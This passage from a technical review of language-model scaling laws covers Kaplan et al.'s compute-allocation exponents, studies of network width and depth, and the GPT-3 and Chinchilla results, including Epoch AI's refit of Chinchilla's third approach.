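- uncorrected: N = 1.6 × 10⁹ × C^0.88
- corrected: N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73

The corrected and uncorrected fits nearly agree at 1 PF-day, which is close to the largest budgets in the study. At a ten-thousandth of a PF-day, the corrected fit gives a model three times as large as the uncorrected fit does. With a batch of half a million tokens, a small budget allows only a few steps, and the only way to get more is to shrink the model. This problem goes away as the budget grows, so the best model size for that batch size rises steeply. Extrapolated to 1,000 PF-days, the uncorrected fit gives about 700 billion parameters and the corrected one about 200 billion.

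The learning-curve formula gives a similar difference. If the batch is far above the critical size, S_min is the number of steps, and minimizing the loss at a fixed batch size gives an allocation exponent of α_S / (α_N + α_S), or 0.91. If the batch is far below the critical size, the exponent is about 0.68. A fixed batch that starts out too large should give an exponent between these two values, which is consistent with 0.88.

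Porian and colleagues later tested the correction by training models. With the fixed batch size and the other main settings of 2020, they found exponents of 0.86 and 0.84 on two datasets. When they tuned the batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting for each model size, but kept the 2020 warmup and method of counting compute, they got 0.72. So the batch-size correction seems to have worked about as intended, and most of the gap between 0.73 and the 0.50 that Hoffmann et al. reported in 2022 must have other causes.

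### Checking the arithmetic

The fitted exponents do not quite lead to the published advice. With 0.076 for parameters, 0.76 for steps and 0.21 for batch size, the formula gives

α_C = 1 / (13.16 + 4.76 + 1.32) = 0.052

and an allocation exponent of 0.052 / 0.076, or 0.68. The appendix of the 2020 paper also has 0.052, but the main text has 0.054 and an allocation exponent of 0.71, which it describes as matching the measured trend to within a few percent. A batch-size exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.21 would produce both of these figures.

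The following table shows how changes in the inputs alter the advice for a thousandfold increase in compute.

| Inputs | Allocation exponent | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | 0.73 | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Exponents as printed | 0.68 | 113 times | 8.9 times |
| Batch-size exponent of 0.25 | 0.71 | 137 times | 7.3 times |
| Step exponent halved to 0.38 | 0.64 | 83 times | 12 times |
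| Parameter exponent raised to 0.095 | 0.63 | 80 times | 13 times |

Rounding and moderate errors in the fits can change the recommended amount of text by a factor of two, but they do not change the main conclusion that parameters should grow much faster than tokens. With the other exponents unchanged, the formula would give equal growth only if the parameter exponent were about 0.165, more than twice the fitted value. An error that large would have to come from the learning curves or from the way compute was counted.

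The formula and the measured trend also disagree about the best model size for a given budget. At 1 PF-day, the fitted constants give a model with about 0.6 billion parameters and 13,000 minimum steps, while the measured trend gives 1.3 billion parameters and 5,400 steps. By the laws for compute and parameters, the larger model would stop about 14 percent above its converged loss, rather than 10 percent. The two choices differ little in loss because the optimum is flat. But 5,400 steps is soon after the end of a 3,000-step warmup, so the measured optimum comes from early in training, where the formula is less reliable.

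### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their advice on dividing compute could not hold indefinitely. Their rule for avoiding overfitting requires data to grow as N^0.74, which is C_min^0.54 if model size follows the advice. But the advice increases data only as C_min^0.27. At 1 PF-day the two amounts are close, at about 28 billion tokens required and 20 billion supplied. At 1,000 PF-days the run would have only about a ninth of the tokens the rule requires.

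The law for data gives the lowest loss that even a very large model can reach on D tokens. If D grows as C_min^0.27, this limit falls as roughly C_min^−0.026. The law for compute predicts a faster fall, as C_min^−0.050, so at some point its predicted loss drops below the limit. At least one of the laws must fail at that point or earlier. Kaplan's team put the crossing at roughly 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The team warned that these numbers could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction.

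The constants in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" support the warning that the crossing point is uncertain, because the two lines are so nearly parallel that small changes in either one move it a long way. With the values in the paper's summary table, the lines cross at about 11,000 PF-days, with 1.2 trillion parameters, 250 billion tokens and a loss of 1.67 nats. The main text gives 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens at 1 PF-day, but the formula next to it works out to about 2 × 10¹⁰. Using the larger figure moves the crossing to about 100,000 PF-days. Taking the data exponent and constant from the joint fit for parameters and data moves it to about 260,000 PF-days and lowers the loss there to 1.42 nats.

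In October 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* found the same contradiction in models of small images and suggested an explanation. Larger models learn more from each token on the first pass, so their learning curves move closer to the limit set by the data. Once a single pass extracts nearly everything, a larger model can't learn faster, and the law for compute must bend to follow the law for data. A blog post, *the scaling inconsistency*, connects this with the 10 percent rule. After one pass, a very efficient model would already be less than 10 percent above its converged loss, so it could follow the rule only by leaving some of its data unused. Beyond that point, developers would have to use much more of their additional compute to train on new text.

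Developers have since trained models with far more compute than the predicted crossing point of 10⁴ PF-days. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 600 times that amount. This does not test the prediction, because it assumed that developers would follow the 2020 advice to increase data slowly.

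### A conjecture about the entropy of text

Kaplan and colleagues also suggested that if models could not usefully grow past the crossing unless their data requirements changed, they might by then have learned everything reliable that text contains. The loss at the crossing, 1.7 nats per token, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of natural language, the unpredictability that no model can remove. They expected the loss to level off at or before this value.

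The estimate can be no more certain than the crossing it comes from. The October follow-up reported that even the GPT-3 results did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) used a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for recent web text, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. At WebText2's average of 4.3 characters per token, this would be about 1.4 nats per token, somewhat below the 2020 figure, although the two values describe different collections of text.

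The irreducible loss may not be a single number. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how well four models predicted web text when given increasing amounts of preceding text. The loss per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of leveling off, though for poetry it seemed to reach a plateau. Kaplan's models had a context of at most 1,024 tokens, or about 4,400 characters, so some of the loss that appeared irreducible might have disappeared with a longer context.

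## 2020–2021: the evidence for holding width and depth in proportion

A developer who follows the 2020 advice to put most new compute into parameters must still decide whether to make the network wider, deeper or both. Kaplan and colleagues tested this and concluded that the choice makes little difference to the loss. Over the next two years, other groups found that the effect of this choice might depend on the size of the model, the kind of data, and whether one measures the loss or something else.

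### The shape tests of Kaplan et al.

Kaplan and colleagues fixed the number of non-embedding parameters and varied one feature of the network at a time: the number of layers, the inner width of the MLP, or the number of attention heads, the parallel units into which each layer's attention is divided. Only the number of heads could change without affecting the parameter count. When they added layers, they narrowed the network to keep 12Ld² about the same, and they made a similar adjustment when they changed the MLP. They used their law for L(N) to correct for the remaining differences in size.

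Kaplan et al. found that the loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes, and that changing the width-to-depth ratio by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. A six-layer network of width 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of the 48-layer GPT-2 shape, although its width-to-depth ratio was 21 times as large.

Kaplan et al. suggested one possible reason. Earlier work on image networks had argued that a deep network behaves like a collection of shallower ones whose outputs add up. If transformers do the same, the exact number of layers should not matter much.

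The advice to keep the width-to-depth ratio constant is a brief remark in the related-work section. Comparing language models with EfficientNet, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "width/depth should remain fixed". In the next sentence they said the precise shape was unimportant compared with the overall scale, and they did not prescribe a best ratio.

Because loss varies so little with the ratio, these results are also weak evidence that the best ratio stays the same as models grow. Suppose the GPT-2 shape has the best ratio for its size, the six-layer network is a full 3 percent worse, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the best ratio on a logarithmic scale. A network with five times the best ratio, or a fifth of it, would then have a loss only about 0.02 nats higher, which is no more than the variation between random seeds. The best ratio could therefore change severalfold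 between small and large models without being detectable in single runs.

### What 3 percent is worth

Whether 3 percent is a small difference depends on what it costs to remove. Under the laws of Kaplan et al., loss falls as N^−0.076 and as C_min^−0.050. To make up for a loss that is 3 percent too high, a developer needs

1.03^(1/0.076) ≈ 1.5 times the parameters, or

1.03^(1/0.050) ≈ 1.8 times the compute.

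The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| Excess loss | Parameters needed to offset it | Compute needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.14 times | 1.22 times |
| 2% | 1.30 times | 1.49 times |
| 3% | 1.48 times | 1.81 times |
| 5% | 1.90 times | 2.65 times |

The parameter figure applies to models trained close to convergence, as these were. The compute figure assumes that the same percentage gap appears in runs that stop earlier. Both are upper limits for this pair of networks, because "within 3 percent" could mean a gap of only 2 percent.

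The 48-layer network's predicted loss was about 2.3 nats, so 3 percent is 0.07 nats, which is more than the variation between runs. If text has an irreducible loss near the 1.7 nats that Kaplan and colleagues conjectured, further scaling could remove only 0.6 nats, and 0.07 is more than a tenth of that.

The claim that performance depends only weakly on shape holds up when shape is compared with scale. A 21-fold change in aspect ratio had no more effect than a 1.5-fold change in parameters, and the study covered models whose sizes differed by a factor of about two million. But a developer with a fixed budget chooses from a much narrower range of sizes, and a shape that raises the loss by 3 percent wastes nearly half the compute.

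### Shape and the exponents

These tests compared models of different shapes at given sizes. Kaplan and colleagues did not fit a separate law for each aspect ratio, so they did not measure whether shape changes the exponents.

If a poor aspect ratio raises the loss by 3 percent at every size, the line on a logarithmic plot moves up but keeps the same slope. The slope changes only if the penalty grows or shrinks with size. For example, if a certain aspect ratio doesn't raise the loss at a million parameters but raises it by 3 percent at a billion, the measured exponent for parameters falls from 0.076 to about 0.072. Putting 0.072 into Kaplan et al.'s formula for dividing compute raises the allocation exponent from 0.68 to 0.70. This change would be hard to detect and would hardly affect their advice on parameters and tokens. A larger change, or a fit that subtracts a floor from the loss, could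 matter more.

The main fit of loss against size also included networks of many different shapes. If the larger networks tended to have better or worse proportions than the smaller ones, some of the measured slope would reflect shape. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the paper does not list its model configurations.

### A best depth that grows with the logarithm of width

In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), Levine, Wies and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem re-examined the published plot of loss against size. The plot had separate curves for the shallowest networks but a single curve for all networks with more than six layers. Up to six layers, deeper networks were clearly better at the same size. The researchers argued that deeper networks are also better beyond six layers, once the networks are wide enough.

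Their theory concerns how well a network can relate one half of its input to the other, which they measured with the separation rank. This is the smallest number of terms needed to write the network's output as a sum, where each term is a function of one half of the input multiplied by a function of the other half. A rank of 1 means that the network cannot model any interaction between the two halves, and a higher rank means that it can represent more complicated dependencies between them.

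In attention, each layer uses the output of the previous layer three times, for the queries, keys and values. The number of input vectors that the network can combine therefore roughly triples with each layer. For a network of depth L and width d, Levine and colleagues proved that the separation rank behaves in two different ways:

- **When L is less than log₃ d,** the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as 3^L × log d. Extra depth is then far more valuable than extra width. A shallower network could match a deeper one only with an enormous increase in width.
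- **When L is greater than log₃ d,** the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as L × d. Depth and width then contribute about equally, because the vectors passed between layers are too narrow to carry all the combinations that the extra layers could form.

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the curve they found was flat because extra layers act like extra members of an ensemble. In Levine's theory, the curve is flat because layers combine the input so effectively that they soon use up the available width. If so, a wider network should benefit from more layers.

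The proofs apply to a simplified transformer without the softmax (which turns the query–key matches into weights that sum to one), the normalization steps or the nonlinear function in the MLP. To test the prediction on ordinary transformers, Levine and colleagues trained networks of 1 million to 600 million parameters, with 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 48 layers. They used a vocabulary of only 2,000 tokens to keep the embeddings a small part of each network. They also trained 11 of the networks three times each and found the loss stable to about the third digit.

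For each pair of neighboring depths, they looked for the width at which the shallower network began to do worse than a deeper one of the same size. They fitted a line to these six crossing points:

ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555 × L

The line fits very well, with an R² of 0.998. Each doubling of the width calls for about 12 more layers, whatever the starting depth. The experiments also showed that below the crossing point, the deeper network could be worse than the shallower one, which the theory had not predicted. Because a network can therefore be too deep as well as too shallow, Levine and colleagues treated the line as giving the best depth for each width.

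The theory supports the logarithmic form of this line but not its slope, which comes entirely from the experiments. When the width doubles, the threshold log₃ d rises by 0.63 layers, about a twentieth of the measured increase. At width 1,600, the threshold is below 7 layers, while the fitted line gives 42.

They then extended the line to the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The ratios in this table follow from the listed depths and widths.

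| Model size | Layers × width as built | Aspect ratio | Layers × width projected as best | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 × 768 | 64 | 23 × 555 | 24 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 85 | 42 × 1,550 | 37 |
| 13 billion | 40 × 5,140 | 129 | 60 × 4,200 | 70 |
| 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 128 | 80 × 13,500 | 169 |
| 1 trillion | none | none | 95 × 30,100 | 317 |

By this projection, the smaller GPT-3 models were too shallow and the largest was too deep. A trillion-parameter model with the same width-to-depth ratio as the largest GPT-3 would have about 172 layers, compared with the projected 95.

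Within the range of the experiments, the line fitted by Levine and colleagues is roughly consistent with a fixed ratio. It gives a best width-to-depth ratio of about 36 at 3 million parameters, 23 at 38 million and 32 at 560 million. The ratio rises steeply only above that size, and the projection extends to a trillion parameters, more than a thousand times the size of any network the group trained. For a network of 100 layers, they put the uncertainty at about 20 percent of the predicted size. This estimate includes the error in the two fitted constants but not the possibility that the trend departs from a straight line.

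The crossing points also do not show how much a wrong depth raises the loss. Two neighboring depths have nearly the same loss near a crossing, so a moderate error in depth there makes little difference. The projected change to the largest GPT-3 would raise its width-to-depth ratio from 128 to 169, an increase of about a third. Kaplan and colleagues had found that varying the ratio 40-fold affected performance only slightly.

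### Images, mathematics and the size of the vocabulary

In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI tested network shape on other kinds of data in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They trained transformers to predict images one color value at a time and to answer generated mathematics problems one character at a time. For each kind of data, they compared networks of the same size but different aspect ratios, trained as close to convergence as was practical.

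The best aspect ratio (width divided by number of layers) depended on the kind of data. It was about 5 for images and mathematics, and at least ten times larger for language, where it was estimated at roughly 100. At 100 million non-embedding parameters, a standard transformer has about 9 layers and a width of 940 if its ratio is 100, or about 69 layers and a width of 350 if its ratio is 5.

The difference may be even larger than these numbers show. In most of their image networks, Henighan and colleagues made the inner parts of each layer only a quarter as wide as usual, so a layer had about 3d² weights instead of 12d². Such a network is twice as wide as a standard one with the same depth and number of parameters, so its aspect ratio is twice as high. The mathematics networks in the shape test had the same internal proportions as language models, which makes them the better comparison.

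The group used a width-to-depth ratio of about 10 for their main scaling runs on images, video and mathematics. These models had a very different shape from language models, but their allocation exponents were similar, between 0.64 and 0.75 compared with 0.73 for language. This was the closest anyone came in 2020 to comparing exponents across aspect ratios. It suggests that a large change in shape need not change the allocation exponent much, but the data changed at the same time. The language exponent also included a correction for batch size that the others did not, and was 0.88 without it.

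Wies, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?*, argued that the best ratio had differed because of the vocabulary, not because of any special property of images. A pixel's color value has only 256 possibilities, while a typical language model has tens of thousands of tokens. With only 256 vectors, the embedding table can span at most 256 dimensions, however long the vectors are, so network width beyond 256 has little use.

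They extended the earlier proof to include this limit. For a network deeper than log₃ d, the logarithm of the separation rank now grows roughly as

L × min(r, d)

where r is the rank of the embedding table, the number of independent dimensions that its vectors span. It can't exceed the size of the vocabulary. Once d is larger than r, more width no longer raises this bound, but more depth still does.

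Wies and colleagues tested the idea on text alone to keep the kind of data the same. Deeper networks of around 100 million parameters did better than shallower ones when the vocabulary was as small as those in the image studies, but the advantage disappeared when the vocabulary was larger than the network's width. This is good evidence that vocabulary accounts for at least part of the gap between images and language, and it means the best aspect ratio for a language model can depend on how developers split text into tokens. This should not affect the crossing points in the earlier study of depth, because its vocabulary of 2,000 tokens was larger than the widths it tested, which reached only about 1,100.

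### Shape after fine-tuning

All of these studies judged a network by its loss on the kind of data it was trained to predict. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Efficiently*, also measured how well networks performed after fine-tuning, which is further training on particular tasks. The group, at Google Research and DeepMind, trained more than 200 networks with 5 million to 30 billion parameters, counting embeddings. The networks were versions of Google's T5, which has one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output. They were pretrained to fill in missing stretches of web text. Most of the main results come from 17 tasks in the GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD collections of language tests.

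The pretraining loss followed model size fairly closely whatever the shape, which agrees with Kaplan et al. The scores after fine-tuning did not. Tay and colleagues highlight two networks of similar size:

| Layers in each stack | Parameters | Pretraining loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.6 billion | 1.46 | 85.1 | 76.5 | 88.1 |
| 32 | 3.8 billion | 1.49 | 86.9 | 79.9 | 89.5 |

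The shallower network had a 2 percent lower loss but scored 3.4 points lower on SuperGLUE. A developer who chose by pretraining loss would have picked the worse network for these tasks.

However, these two networks differ in more than their ratio of width to depth. Both pass vectors of length 1,024 between layers, but the shallow one makes up for its missing layers with an MLP four times as wide inside and four times as many attention heads. Its heads have a combined width of 16,384, which is 16 times the width of the network. Wies and colleagues had criticized this feature in the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters. They argued that vectors of length 1,024 could not carry what such large attention layers computed, and estimated that about 45 percent of the model's parameters were redundant. The low scores of the 12-layer network may therefore come from its oversized attention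 as much as from its lack of depth.

A broader set of comparisons supports the preference for depth. Tay and colleagues added layers to smaller standard T5 models and compared them with the next size up. The scores below are averages over GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD.

| Standard model | Loss | Score | Deeper alternative | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 223 million | 1.752 | 79.16 | Small with 24 layers, 193 million | 1.783 | 79.92 |
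| Large, 738 million | 1.605 | 82.87 | Base with 36 layers, 621 million | 1.626 | 82.89 |
| XL, 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 84.38 | Large with 36 layers, 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 85.27 |
| XXL, 11.3 billion | 1.430 | 85.20 | XL with 32 layers, 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 85.42 |

In every row, the deeper network has fewer parameters and a higher loss, but at least as good a score. The first row is the best test of width against depth because Small and Base have different widths (512 and 768), while Large, XL and XXL all have a width of 1,024 and differ inside their layers. On 12 further tasks, the 24-layer Small network beat Base on seven, tied on four and lost on one, though the margins were all below one point.

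Adding eight layers to each stack of XL raised its parameters from 2.9 to 3.8 billion, but its loss rose slightly, from 1.487 to 1.500, when under any of the 2020 laws it should have fallen. Differences of about 1 percent in these losses may reflect how well each network trained rather than its shape. The gains in score for the two largest alternatives are harder to dismiss, since those networks had only about a third as many parameters as the models they matched.

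Tay and colleagues recommended adding depth before anything else, and found that the efficiency gains tapered off at around 32 to 36 layers. They also found that a change that helped a small model could affect a large one differently. A rule about proportions derived from small models, such as a fixed aspect ratio, may therefore not hold for large ones.

### The cost of running layers in sequence

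Parameter and operation counts do not fully capture how much depth slows a network. The 36-layer Base network of Tay and colleagues needed about 15 percent fewer operations than Large but completed 3 training steps per second, compared with Large's 4. They saw a similar slowdown with image transformers, where a 24-layer network used 11 percent fewer operations than a wider standard one but ran about 9 percent slower. The deeper network was 0.8 percentage points more accurate at recognizing images from ten examples of each class.

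Both deep networks were slower because their layers must run in sequence. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that wide networks are easier to divide among chips, and that splitting a deep network into groups of layers eventually requires larger batches. For this reason, Levine and colleagues welcomed their own projection that very large models should grow mainly in width. Tay and colleagues had tested their preference for deeper models on at most 64 chips, and expected it to hold only within a certain hardware limit.

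## 2020–2022: from GPT-3 to Chinchilla

In May 2020, four months after the scaling-law paper, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Over the next two years, several laboratories built larger models and trained most of them on about as much text as GPT-3. In March 2022, DeepMind concluded in its Chinchilla study that these models were far too large for the compute used to train them.

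### The eight sizes of GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each to see whether both the loss and the scores on language tasks would improve smoothly with size. GPT-3 was the largest of the eight. Kaplan and his nine co-authors on the scaling-law paper all worked on the project. The parameter counts below include embeddings.

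| Parameters | Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 × 768 | 64 | 2,400 |
| 350 million | 24 × 1,024 | 43 | 860 |
| 760 million | 24 × 1,536 | 64 | 395 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 85 | 230 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 × 2,560 | 80 | 110 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 128 | 45 |
| 13 billion | 40 × 5,140 | 129 | 23 |
| 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 128 | 1.7 |

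The aspect ratio doubles between the smallest model and the largest, but it drops to 43 at the second size and stays at about 128 for the last three. Width grows 16-fold and depth 8-fold. With a fixed ratio, both would have grown about 12.7-fold.

Brown and colleagues chose these shapes to run efficiently and to spread the work evenly over their GPUs. They justified this by citing the finding of Kaplan et al. that loss is not very sensitive to shape within a broad range. They did not treat the remark about keeping width/depth fixed as a rule.

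GPT-3's developers followed earlier work in giving larger models larger batches and lower learning rates. They used measurements of the gradient noise scale during training to guide the batch size, which grew from 0.5 million tokens for the smallest models to 3.2 million for the largest. Citing the analysis of Kaplan et al., they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, about the same as RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model with 355 million parameters.

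To check the law for compute, Brown and colleagues added six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and plotted the training curves of all 14 against compute. They left embeddings out of both counts. The trend they fitted was

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

with C in PF-days. The exponent is close to the 0.050 of Kaplan et al., and means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10 percent. At GPT-3's own compute, roughly 3,650 PF-days, the line gives 1.73 nats. They saw at most a slight departure from a power law over two more orders of magnitude of compute. This was good evidence for the law relating loss to compute, but it said little about how best to divide the compute, because every model had the same number of tokens.

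GPT-3 did not closely follow the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. For 3,650 PF-days of compute, the published trend gives between 310 and 520 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, and between 100 and 170 billion tokens. GPT-3 was smaller and trained on more text.

### A common budget of 300 billion tokens

Other developers increased the number of parameters but trained on roughly the same amount of text. Most of the figures below come from a list by Hoffmann and colleagues, and compute is calculated as 6ND.

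| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 768 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

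PaLM (2022) is an exception in its number of training tokens, though its ratio of tokens to parameters is similar. Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, may be another, but one version of the Chinchilla paper lists its training tokens as 168 billion and another as 768 billion.

If the number of tokens is constant, model size grows in direct proportion to compute, an allocation exponent of 1 compared with 0.73 in Kaplan et al. Compute rose 2.7-fold from GPT-3 to MT-NLG, and the 2020 exponents predict 2.1 times the parameters and 1.3 times the tokens for that increase. MT-NLG had three times the parameters and 10 percent fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the constant token budget both to Kaplan et al. and to GPT-3's training setup, but it looks more like a copy of GPT-3 than an application of the law.

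A shortage of text does not explain it either, at least at DeepMind. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. They trained each on 300 billion tokens, less than 13 percent of the roughly 2.35 trillion in their dataset. From smallest to largest, the models' aspect ratios were 64, 64, 128, 85, 128 and 205. The largest, Gopher, had 80 layers of width 16,384, so it was much wider for its depth than GPT-3.

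### Forecasts that used scaling laws

People also used scaling laws to predict future AI systems. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* fitted the relation between GPT-3's benchmark scores and its loss, and used the laws of Kaplan et al. to estimate the loss of larger models. It could not extrapolate the loss directly from GPT-3's eight sizes, because the smaller models, trained on 300 billion tokens, had used "inefficiently much data" by the 2020 standard. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* assumed budgets of 1 to 100 billion dollars, estimated that the largest runs would use 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ operations, and derived the likely number of parameters from scaling laws.

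The most detailed of these forecasts was a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, which she wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her formula is

training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience, and P is its number of parameters. H, the "effective horizon length", is roughly how many seconds of experience the training needs for one useful piece of feedback. K × P^α is the number of these pieces of feedback and comes from what she calls an "empirically-derived scaling law". A worked example in the report uses 1,700 × P^0.8.

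Her central estimate of P is about 3 × 10¹⁴. With the values from the example, a model of that size needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ pieces of feedback, or about two per parameter. At 10¹⁶ operations per second and a horizon of one second, training takes about 6.5 × 10³⁰ operations, near the lower end of her range of medians, 10³¹ to 10³⁸.

Cotra's exponent of 0.8 implies that data grows more slowly than parameters. It is close to the 0.74 in Kaplan et al.'s rule for avoiding overfitting, and much higher than the 0.37 implied by their advice on dividing compute (0.27 divided by 0.73). Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would require nine times as much data in this example. A ninefold error is large for someone planning a training run but small in Cotra's estimate, where the uncertainty about the horizon alone covers seven orders of magnitude.

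### The DeepMind experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues asked which N and D give the lowest loss for a fixed compute C. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, most with more than 500 million, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They included embeddings in both the parameter and compute counts.

Hoffmann et al. also matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. In their tests, a cosine schedule more than 25 percent longer than the run clearly raised the final loss, because training stopped while the learning rate was still too high. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan et al. to the earlier study's use of a single fixed schedule.

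They then estimated the allocation exponent in three ways, which they called Approaches 1, 2 and 3.

#### Approach 1: the lower envelope of the training curves

The team trained each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. The learning rate fell tenfold over each run. They smoothed and interpolated the loss curves to get a loss for every amount of compute along each run.

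At each of 1,500 levels of compute C, Hoffmann et al. picked the run with the lowest loss and recorded its parameter count N and number of training tokens D. All the selected points came from the last 15 percent of a run, when the learning rate had almost fully decayed. Fitting power laws to these points gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

#### Approach 2: the best size at each fixed compute

Here the team chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving larger models fewer tokens to keep total compute the same, and used only the final loss of each run in their analysis.

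Plotted against model size, the losses at a fixed compute budget form a U-shaped curve. Loss rises on the left because the models are too small and on the right because they have seen too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. A power law fitted through the nine best sizes gave N ∝ C^0.49, where N is model size and C is compute. A parabola only approximates the true curve, which can bias the estimated minimum.

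They repeated this with four budgets on two other datasets and found exponents of 0.50 for C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 for code from GitHub.

#### Approach 3: a formula for the loss

The third method fits the formula with a floor to the final losses from both sets of runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues explained the size term as the amount by which even a perfectly trained transformer's loss would exceed the entropy of the text, because a network of size N can represent only some of the possible predictors. Theory for simpler cases suggests an exponent of one half for both the size and data terms, but the fitted exponents were lower.

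They chose the five constants to minimize the errors in the logarithm of the loss, measured with the Huber loss. They set it to square errors below about 0.1 percent and count larger ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of outliers. To avoid a poor local minimum, they started the search from a grid of 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result.

As before, the best size for a given compute is where αA / N^α equals βB / D^β. Solving for N with D = C / 6N gives the allocation exponent and also a constant factor, G:

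N = G × (C / 6)^a, with a = β / (α + β) and G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

The best number of tokens is D = (1/G) × (C / 6)^(1−a). The constants A and B affect only G, which moves the line up or down, and E has no effect. But a fit that gets β wrong usually gets B wrong too, so both the slope and the level of the line can be off.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with an allocation exponent of 0.46. The table below compares the three approaches. The ranges come from refitting each one to 100 random samples of the data.

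| Approach | Exponent a | 10th to 90th percentile | Tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters | At 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 20 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 27 | 94 |

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Their first two approaches agree closely. The third differs by only 0.04 in the exponent, but for a trillion-parameter model it predicts a need for more than four times as much text as the first. They explained the difference by saying that the best model size grows a little more slowly at high compute than a power law predicts, and that the Huber loss had made the fit ignore many of the smaller runs as outliers.

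### The error in Approach 3

Two years later, Epoch AI found a simpler explanation in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered part of it from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper. They converted the plot to a vector file, read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and worked out the loss from the dot's color, to within about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs. They left out five with very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and refitted the same formula to the other 240.

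| Fit | E | A | B | α | β | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.452 |
| Published, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.456 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.513 |

The last column applies β / (α + β) to each row. Besiroglu and colleagues identified two problems with the published fit.

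The first was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, and because D is so large, this makes the data term 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens. The unrounded values remained as comments in the paper's source file.

The second problem was that DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it had converged, because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The DeepMind team later confirmed this. The early stop also explains the very narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455, because the constants hardly moved from their starting values when the team refitted the formula to random samples. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

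Their standard error for a is about 0.02, so the refit is compatible with one half and with Approaches 1 and 2. It gives about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, where they found that the published fit implied about 70. The correction therefore strengthens the main conclusion of 2022. The individual constants are still imprecise. B has a standard error of about 1,300, more than half its value, and the refit moved the estimated floor E by 0.12 nats. The choice between the two sets of constants therefore matters to anyone who uses the formula to predict losses and not just to divide compute.

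### What each rule gives for Gopher's budget

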